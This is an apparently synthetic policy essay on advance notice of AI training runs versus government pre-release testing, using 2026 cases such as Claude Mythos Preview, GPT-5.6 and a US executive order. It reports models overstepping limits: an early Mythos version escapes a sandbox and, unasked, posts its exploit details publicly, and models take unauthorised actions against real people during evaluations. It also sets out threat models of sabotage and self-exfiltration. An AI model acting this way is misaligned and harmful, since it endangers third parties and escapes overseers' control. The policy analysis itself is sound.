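# Advance notice of large AI training runs compared with pre-release testing as a warning to governments

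## The stages of building a model and when a government could learn of it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, and governments worry that later ones could help people build biological or chemical weapons. A government can get warning of a new model in two main ways. In pre-release testing, a government body or outside tester examines the finished or nearly finished model before the public can use it. With advance notice, the developer tells the government that it plans or has begun a training run (the long computation in which a model learns from data) above a certain size. The United States and Britain have bodies that test models. The European Union requires advance notice, and the United States also did for a while after 2023.

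A government can receive notice of a training run near the start of a model's development, while testing usually comes near the end, so the value of each depends on what happens in between.

### From chips to release

Work on a model starts with computer chips and the electricity to run them. Long before training, the developer knows how many chips it will have, where they will be and what will power them. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists all of this among the information companies could give governments ahead of a run. Some of it is hard to hide, since satellite images show gas turbines and connections to nearby power plants. But a building site is evidence only of capacity, so an official who knows about a new data centre doesn't yet know which model the company will train there, or when.

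Developers next do small trial runs. They seldom publish much about these, but *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives an unusually full account of how the team built six open models at a university institute in Abu Dhabi. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The team first trained much smaller models to learn how the best settings change with size, then extrapolated to the big ones. It also chose its mix of training data by predicting how a full-sized model would score on standard tests. So before the expensive run starts, a careful developer has expected dates, an estimate of the computation needed and some forecast of the model's ability. A government could have all three at this point. Belfield answers the complaint that reporting would be a burden by saying that companies already hold this information.

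Pre-training is the expensive run, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text and code. It takes most of the computation. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, treats the start of this run as the start of a model's life and excludes the trial runs. Developers can test a model while pre-training is under way. The K2 Team saved a copy of its models about every 250 steps and usually kept one every 5,000 steps for evaluation, and its flagship model's run lasted 450,000 steps. A government could therefore ask for interim test scores or for the copies themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) raises the idea of evaluating models during training as well as after it, to spot threats sooner. However,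 a half-trained text predictor is a poor guide to what the finished model will do.

Many developers then add a middle stage of training. The K2 flagship's middle stage used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, including long documents and records of AI agents at work.

Post-training turns the result into something people can use. The K2 Team made five copies of its flagship and used reinforcement learning to train each in one area, such as search or scientific reasoning. A program scored the outcomes, and training reinforced whatever worked. The team then merged the copies into one model and finished by training it on worked demonstrations. This took 13.3 days, not counting gaps between stages. By this point the developer can measure abilities directly and may have written evidence to share. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026,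 calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning. If companies write such documents, governments could ask to read them.

Developers often start using a model internally before post-training ends, and they may never release some models. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) uses the term "internal deployment" for making a model available only inside the developer's company, temporarily or permanently. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release in 2023. Anthropic gave its staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training.

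At this stage the developer knows what its staff do with the model and how long it works without supervision, but outsiders know very little. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) proposed that companies disclose both, along with how the internal model relates to the ones on sale. They conceded that such disclosures could alert competitors to a new pre-training run well before release, so they suggested giving regulators and auditors the sensitive details first and the public a summary later. That seems right, even from the standpoint of those who defend secrecy, since their concern is what competitors would learn.

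 A regulator that keeps the details confidential gives rivals nothing.

Developers test their own models at every stage, but outside testers usually get access near the end. Developers can also release a model in steps. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model in April 2026, to selected partners working on cyber defence. By June it was releasing a new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026).

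### How big a run is and how long it takes

The usual measure of a run's size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP per second is a measure of speed. The EU sets the threshold for mandatory notice at 10^25 FLOP, and the US order of 2023 set it at 10^26.

For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, there is a simple estimate:

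training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI models, the 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Running a token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to correct the parameters takes about four more. The K2 family includes a dense model with 32.2 billion parameters in its main body, and the team pre-trained it on 21.9 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers by 6 gives about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under half the EU threshold.

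The estimate is far too high for a mixture-of-experts model if it counts all the parameters, because such a model uses only some of them on each token. The K2 flagship uses about 23.6 billion of its 376 billion parameters, so its pre-training on 15.1 trillion tokens took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. An official who used the full 376 billion would get 3.4 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model was far over the EU line.

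Once the compute is known, the length of the run follows:

duration = training compute ÷ (number of chips × operations per second that each chip achieves)

The last term should be lower than the chip's advertised speed, which no chip reaches in a large run. The Commission's guidelines give a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100, a common training chip. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30–50%. At 40% of its peak, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

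A developer with 100,000 such chips could perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the same runs would take about 29 and 289 days. Real runs also lose time to breakdowns, and the K2 Team had to go back to earlier saved copies of its flagship model when training became unstable.

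A compute threshold fixes the size of a run but not its length, so the amount of notice it gives varies. A report on the first day of a 10^26 run arrives more than nine months before pre-training ends on the smaller cluster and one month before it ends on the larger. Developers have used both more chips and longer runs; Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training. A developer can also report before the first day, because it allocates chips in advance and can use that allocation to estimate the run's compute. The Commission expects developers to make this estimate before the run begins, with an error of no more than 30%.

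### Warning time

Warning time is the time between when a government learns of a model and when the model can first do harm. Some people think harm becomes possible at public release, when outside criminals or careless users can first get access to the model, and others think it becomes possible at the first internal use.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues for the earlier date. METR, which evaluates AI models, compared pre-release testing to crash tests for cars, which make sense when the product mainly endangers its buyers. But a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. An employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended and sabotage research or copy itself outside the company. Thieves could also steal the weights, the file of parameters that is all anyone needs to run the model, and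 METR noted that this risk remains even if the company stops using the model. By that reasoning, even internal use is a slightly late end point, though a company can record its date.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff could use an early version of the model from 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. The card announcing the limited release is dated 7 April, 42 days later. For GPT-4, the gap was about six months.

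The timeline below is hypothetical. The 29-day run comes from the calculation above, and the 42-day gap comes from Mythos Preview. The developer's month of notice and the government testers' access two weeks before release are assumptions.

| Day | Event | Days left before internal use | Days left before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | Developer gives notice | 75 | 117 |
| 0 | Pre-training starts | 45 | 87 |
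| 29 | Pre-training ends | 16 | 58 |
| 45 | Internal use starts | 0 | 42 |
| 73 | Government testers get the model | 28 days too late | 14 |
| 87 | Public release | 42 days too late | 0 |

Testing gives a government two weeks of warning before a model's release, while advance notice gives almost four months. Advance notice also gives two and a half months of warning before internal use, but testing gives none. These figures depend on the assumptions, but testing gives no warning of internal use whenever staff start using a model before government testers see it.

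### Knowing that a model is coming and knowing what it can do

Advance notice reaches a government earlier than test results do, but the two warnings contain different information. An official who reads a notice learns that a model of a certain size will exist by a certain date. Finding out what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network, mostly has to wait until there is a model to examine.

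Developers can give governments some idea of a model's capabilities before training by forecasting them. Belfield suggested that governments compare four reported figures: the length of the run, its compute, the size of the dataset and the expected capability. These should be consistent with one another, given how past models have improved with scale, so a mismatch would be a reason to ask questions. He accepted that forecasts can't be perfect and that surprises happen during training.

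Anthropic saw early signs during training that Mythos Preview would have very strong general capabilities, which is why it held the 24-hour review. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks. The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* explained that the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. A government that knew the compute, the dates and a description of the data would have had good reason to expect a strong model, but it is hard to see how it could have worked out from that information that browsers and operating systems needed urgent repair.

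Developers often learn what a model can do before they release it, and can warn governments at that point. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. Such a report comes later than notice of a planned run but earlier than most outside testing, and its value depends on how well and how candidly the developer has tested its own model.

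In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone based a reporting scheme on this gradual growth of knowledge. Developers would file a "training run report" before training, update it during the run, and complete it before and after release, ideally giving at least a month's notice of both training and release. They argued that access to the model is no substitute for these reports, because a tester can't discover how much compute a developer used from using the model, and a government may lack the staff to repeat some of the developer's evaluations. They also thought officials could learn useful things by using the model themselves that no report would contain.

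A government can have both advance notice and pre-release testing, but its staff, its legal powers and developers' patience are limited, so it has to decide which to prioritise. Whether earlier but vaguer notice is more useful than later but more specific testing depends largely on what the government would do with the time. Hiring testers or protecting a data centre against spies takes months and requires little detail about the model. Repairing a particular piece of software requires that detail, and two weeks may not be long enough.

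## Government testing before release in the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain now rely mainly on pre-release testing to learn about new models. In the United States, the tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. In Britain, it is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No law requires developers to give either body a model, so both work by agreement with the companies.

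### The agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024. The institute planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements and to work closely with its British counterpart, according to a news story on longform.social. The government-technology site MeriTalk reported that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

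On 5 May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced them in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers let CAISI evaluate models before and after public release, and frequently supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and CAISI can run tests in classified facilities. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that developers still hadn't released. The announcement gives no minimum period of access and doesn't mention notifying CAISI before a training run starts.

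British access dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. This access still depends on the developers' consent. The UK government describes the institute's testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body, and credits it with helping companies find and fix weaknesses before their systems are widely used.

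### How a test works

The developer picks a version of the model, usually one from late in post-training, and gives the testers access. Ideally, they can test it with the safeguards off, to measure what the model is able to do, and with the safeguards on, to try to get past them as a criminal would. They need the version without safeguards because a model's refusal to write an attack program doesn't show whether it could write one.

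UK AISI measures cyber skill in two ways, which the Korean news site Digital Today described in an article on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In capture-the-flag exercises, the model has to find a weakness in a piece of software and write code that exploits it. In a cyber range, it has to work through a simulated computer network. AISI explains that experts build each range as a chain of attacks starting from a first foothold in the network, and that the model has to complete the chain without human help.

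The tests themselves carry some risk. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during UK AISI's evaluations. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards.

The testers then report to the developer, which can fix its safeguards and ask for another round of testing. They also report within government. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, which brings together specialists in AI and national security from several agencies. UK AISI is part of a ministry, so its findings can reach ministers quickly, and it publishes some of them.

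For years, developers in both countries decided alone whether to release a model after government testing, and they could treat the findings as advice. That changed in the United States in June 2026.

### What testing shows that a notice can't

UK AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April 2026. The model succeeded 71.4% of the time on average on the institute's hardest set of capture-the-flag tasks, compared with 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview. It solved one reverse-engineering task (figuring out how a program works without its source code) in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. The institute thought a human expert might need about 12 hours for that task. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's end-to-end attack simulations.

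The gap of 2.8 percentage points between the two models probably doesn't mean much. It matters more that a second company had reached the same level. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (2026) reports the institute's conclusion that the recent gains are not confined to one family of models. Governments couldn't have learned this from notices of two large training runs.

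Tests can also detect a jump in ability between one model and the next. Irregular, a private security firm, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on one set of scenarios rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. On another set, which uses real software with no planted weaknesses, Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws. However, most of the medium and hard challenges in that set remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category. An official deciding how urgently to protect hospitals or banks would want to know both what Astra gained and what it still could not do.

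Testing is also the only way to check safeguards, because they don't exist yet when a training run starts. *US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (2024) reports that American testers got round the built-in safeguards of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most cases. Developers have since added more layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, lists training the model to refuse, classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer midway, and scans of some conversations. OpenAI used over 700,000 chip-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards).

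All these results come from artificial conditions. UK AISI's ranges have lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off an alarm, so success in one doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company. The British government similarly cautions that the institute's first public report is neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risk. Tests can also underestimate a model if the testers fail to draw out everything it can do. The scores are most useful for comparing models.

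### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, after the April announcement of Mythos Preview raised alarm about AI hacking. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of cyber skill. Developers can ask officials whether a model "under development" qualifies. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom they select together with officials. The order expressly creates no licence or permit requirement.

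The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. An earlier draft set a longer period, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described in May as at least 90 days before public release. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) described it as up to 90 days and said some industry officials had pushed for 14. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) also gives 90 days for the earlier drafts. According to Just Security, Trump pulled the May draft hours before the signing ceremony over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. If Axios had the wording right, the period changed from a minimum of 90 days to a maximum of 30, although the two periods end at different points.

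The order doesn't require notice before training. The closest it comes is the option to ask about a model under development, which a developer could in principle use months before release. But officials would have to answer by measuring the model's cyber skill, which they can't do until the model has some, whereas a compute threshold can apply to a model that is only planned. The benchmark also covers only cyber skill, so a model whose main danger lay in biology could fall outside the review.

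The order did provide a way to act on the results. It told the Treasury to work with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days. Companies and agencies would use it to coordinate their searches for software flaws, confirm the flaws they found and decide which to fix first.

### Officials enter the release decision

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which were already on the market. Anthropic had to suspend both for all customers. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies on 26 June, and that Fable 5 returned some days later.

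Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to restrict the model to a small set of approved partners, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June. Axios called it the first such request to an American AI company ahead of a release. OpenAI gave about 20 organisations access the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the preview, and it kept testing during it. The company said the government supported a wider launch unless concerns arose in what Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) called the "additional testing period". The administration approved the wider launch on 8 July.

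So test findings could now delay a release, whatever the order's text provides. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the programme is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's product. The think tank firmly opposes the administration but accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that officials acted without published rules or clear authority from Congress. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has also called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime, which suggests that the description isn't just partisan.

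A company that fears export controls has good reason to let officials test its model before launch. It also has a reason to show them as little as possible before that testing, since an earlier look gives them longer to object. The order does not require earlier disclosure, so a company can satisfy the government while giving it only a few weeks' warning.

### The framework and the Accord

Officials finished the review framework by the 1 August deadline, as Semafor reported, and presented it to a select group of companies on 4 August, but didn't publish it. Those who attended couldn't scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, so outsiders depend largely on their memory of it. In a coalition letter the same day, the policy nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies urged the president to release the text. It was still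 secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed what remained unclear in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

The main leak about the framework is Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. One person told Axios that companies were simply supposed to know when they were making a frontier model. During the 30-day review, officials from across the administration examine the models, which are kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.

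Officials also encouraged companies to hold back early versions and send ones as close to public release as possible. This makes sense because early versions are a poor guide to the finished model, and testers can't judge unfinished safeguards. But it also means the government gets its first good look at a model at the very end of development. Testers could examine an early version for dangerous skills and a late one for safeguards, though this would double their work.

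Axios wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean the developer's own staff. If that's right, the framework would restrict internal use for a month, which no other part of the American system does. Staff could still have used the model for weeks before the review began.

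The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. This is a large omission because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. UK AISI found in 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months, and its later measurements, which run to February 2026, show a shorter lag. The institute warned that these findings don't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. Still, if a government tests only closed models, the skills it finds may be freely available within a year in open models whose developers have not agreed to warn anyone. Several of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies.

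Britain has its own reason to want the framework's text, because the most important models UK AISI tests are American. Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, and Axios couldn't establish whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. If the US government decides who sees American models first, whether the British government gets a warning could depend on American permission as well as on the companies' goodwill.

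On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks whether the controls work, and a board committee oversees everyone. Trump called the two-page document morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

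Mascellino's account includes no period of government access and no promise to announce a training run. The Accord does cover training, which the June order barely does, but the information goes to the company's own board. An auditor might well learn of a dangerous model months before CAISI does, but would have no stated duty to pass on the information.

The signatories set dates for these commitments at a meeting with officials in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have its internal team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

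### How long testers have had

Press reports and the dates around each release give a rough idea of how many days testers have spent with a particular model. Neither CAISI's May announcement nor the June order includes those figures.

In April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's o3 before its planned release. Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023, and one of them told Criddle that they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. METR, which also tested o3, wrote that it had tested the model for a relatively short time and with only simple software around it, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. The American and British institutes similarly warned in their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they had limited time and resources,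 and that with more of both they might have found more.

For 2026, the record mostly gives the dates of surrounding events. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company concluded from a few days of tests that Astra might be "Critical" for cyber risk, and published its August warning the next day. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating and said the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI launched the model on 3 September, according to Mathrubhumi (2026).

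| Model | What the dates cover | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Testing before release | 6 months |
| o3 (2025) | Testing before planned release, for some testers | Under 1 week |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | First staff use to limited release | 42 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | Suspension under export controls to partial return | 14 days |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Limited preview to approval of wider launch | 12 days |
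| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Public warning in August to launch | At most 33 days |

Only the figures for GPT-4 and o3 measure how long testers had, and those testers weren't necessarily from a government. The others measure intervals around a release, and officials may have used all of that time or very little. Officials had seen GPT-5.6's capabilities before the preview began, so the 12 days understate how long they knew about the model. Even so, none of the 2026 intervals is longer than six weeks.

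The June order could give officials slightly more time. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and then limited the model to trusted partners for 12 days, as happened with GPT-5.6, officials would have 42 days before public release. That would be long by recent standards, but shorter than the two months it took to find some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities. Testers have better tools now, but the models they examine are also far more capable.

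### Changes after a test

A test result applies to one version of a model, used in one way. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.6 card that it continually changes its models, and that scores can vary between snapshots even for models already on sale. It planned to update the card for the wider launch. Some changes improve safety. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, repairs the weakness and tests again. Other changes can make the model more capable without new training. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI planned options for longer reasoning and an "ultra" mode that splits work among several sub-agents. The card gives results as curves because scores depend on how much effort the model spends on a problem. Testers who tried only the lower settings could underestimate what customers will be able to do with the same weights.

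CAISI's agreements allow for this by including assessment after release, which helps with repairs but comes too late to serve as a warning.

New models also arrive quickly. OpenAI launched Astra 69 days after the GPT-5.6 preview. If all five companies with CAISI agreements released a covered model that often, and each review took the full 30 days, officials would have an average of about two reviews under way at a time, and sometimes three or more. Each would need secure facilities and expert staff. Knowing developers' release plans in advance would help officials schedule these, but they currently have no right to see those plans.

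## Claude Mythos Preview: which governments were told, and when

Anthropic chose when to tell governments about Claude Mythos Preview. Some US officials and Britain's AI Security Institute knew of the model before the company announced it on 7 April 2026. There is no public sign that Anthropic told the European Commission before then, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get to test even a successor model until about September. Several of the most important dates remain unpublished.

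| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from limited release |
|---|---|---|
| Not public | Pre-training starts and ends | Unknown |
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version | −42 |
| Not public | Anthropic first briefs US officials | −9 or earlier |
| Not public | UK AISI first gets the model | Before 0 |
| 26 March | A leak reveals the model | −12 |
| 29 March | First press report of private warnings to US officials | −9 |
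| 7 April | Limited release to selected organisations | 0 |
| 13 April | UK AISI publishes its test results | 6 |
| 15 April | Commission's first meeting with Anthropic about the model | 8 |
| 30–31 May | Anthropic tells the Commission that ENISA can have access | 53–54 |
| 12 June | US order bars foreign nationals from the successor model | 66 |
| 30 June | US lifts the order | 84 |
| 2 August | Commission's enforcement powers begin | 117 |
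| 10 September | Commission confirms that ENISA is testing the successor | 156 |

### Why the model alarmed governments

Large programs contain flaws that their developers don't know about, called zero-days. Attackers especially value them because no fix exists yet. Finding one and writing an exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in) used to take rare skill.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, nearly all of them without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's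 servers, to go from ordinary user access to complete control of a machine.

Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could find flaws too, but it was bad at exploiting them. In several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice. On a later version of this test, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. The result is a little less impressive because almost every success used the same two flaws and the test left out some of the browser's defences. Mythos Preview still did better than its predecessors when Anthropic removed those two flaws.

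Some observers pointed out that Anthropic stood to gain from the hype, so it mattered that someone else had tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports how the model did on the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thought would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, and was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in.

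### Before the announcement

The system card gives no training dates. Pre-training must have ended by 24 February, when staff got an early version, and by 26 March Anthropic had drafted a post describing training as complete. A government would have to ask Anthropic how long before February it could have heard about the model.

Anthropic also shared early versions with some outside pilot users. In one internal test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a sealed-off computer and send the researcher a message. The model escaped, gained broad access to the internet and sent the message. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites. METR had this kind of risk in mind when it argued that danger begins with internal use. No public evidence shows that any government knew of the model when internal use began.

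The public learned of the model by accident. On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a store that anyone could search. The files included the draft post, in which the company called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and said it planned to give defenders early access. Anthropic confirmed that some customers were already trying the model.

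Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks in 2026 much more likely. This is the earliest dated evidence of a warning to the US government. The briefings may have started weeks earlier, but Axios didn't date them or name the officials. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in mid-April that the company had briefed the Trump administration.

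Not every US agency that was briefed on the model got access to it. An Anthropic official told Axios that the company had briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants. By 21 April, CAISI was reportedly testing the model and the National Security Agency was using it, but CISA still didn't have access. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, though it's unclear whether that was the reason.

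In March, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was negotiating in April to use the model anyway. State officials had less direct information. Cal OES's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin that California's emergency office issued on 28 April, relied partly on the security company Palo Alto Networks for its account of what Anthropic had said.

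Britain was better placed. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos before release (transcript in Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government won't say when access began. In March, another minister was asked about a different company's model and replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it can test (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

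In the system card, Anthropic describes an unnamed tester who tried an early version of the model on simulated networks before release. The model was the first to complete an attack on a corporate network, but it failed on a simulation of industrial equipment. UK AISI later published the same two results, so it was probably the tester, although the card says the corporate attack would take a human over 10 hours and UK AISI says 20. If so, UK AISI had the model early enough to run its tests and for Anthropic to write them up by 7 April. That suggests a lead of weeks rather than days, but this is a guess.

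### What defenders did with the restricted release

Anthropic called its limited release Project Glasswing and named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Some partners had already used the model for several weeks to search their own systems for flaws, so that they could repair them before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, whose volunteers maintain much of the software that others depend on.

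The model could find flaws much faster than people could fix them. In mid-April, Cyber Daily reported that 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. For many of these, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that lets the company prove later that it knew about a flaw without revealing the flaw now.

By 2 June, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that the bottleneck had become checking, reporting and repairing them. Many partners were also using the model to write repairs and to check new code before shipping it. Anthropic didn't say there how many of the flaws partners had fixed, which would be the most useful number for judging what the head start achieved.

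The same announcement extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in fields that the first group had covered poorly, such as power, water and healthcare. They started at least eight weeks after the first partners. The head start from early access was already shrinking, because UK AISI had found by 30 April that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

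Governments could also act without working on any code. On 15 April, two British ministers wrote to business leaders to warn that AI models were becoming able to do work that once required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, *AI cyber threats*, 2026). The government's notice about the letter cited UK AISI's findings on Mythos (Wired-Gov, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026). In the United States, the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve reportedly met the heads of the biggest banks.

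### Why Brussels waited

The Commission first met Anthropic about the model on 15 April. "We need information when it comes to these risks," its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters the next day, according to The Star's *EU in talks with Anthropic over risks of AI model Mythos*. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that Politico had asked eight European cybersecurity agencies about the model, and only Germany's was in talks with Anthropic, though it couldn't test the model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models, was in regular contact with Anthropic under a voluntary code of practice. It wouldn't say whether they had discussed Mythos, so it may have known more than it disclosed.

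EU law may have given the Commission little power to act. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic hadn't put the model on the market. Doing so would have triggered binding obligations, including a duty to notify the Commission. But The Decoder noted that under the Commission's guidelines, even internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service offered in the EU, or if it affects the rights of people there. A company whose engineers write much of its software with a new model might well meet that test. The Commission said it was looking into how EU law applied.

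Even if Anthropic did have duties, the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August. From that date it could demand access to models and order companies to reduce risks, Pisonero Hernández explained in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Before then it could only make requests. In May, Anthropic declined an invitation to a European Parliament hearing on Mythos, reportedly because of the short notice. LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the AI Office's talks with Anthropic still hadn't led to access. Regnier responded by pointing to the August date.

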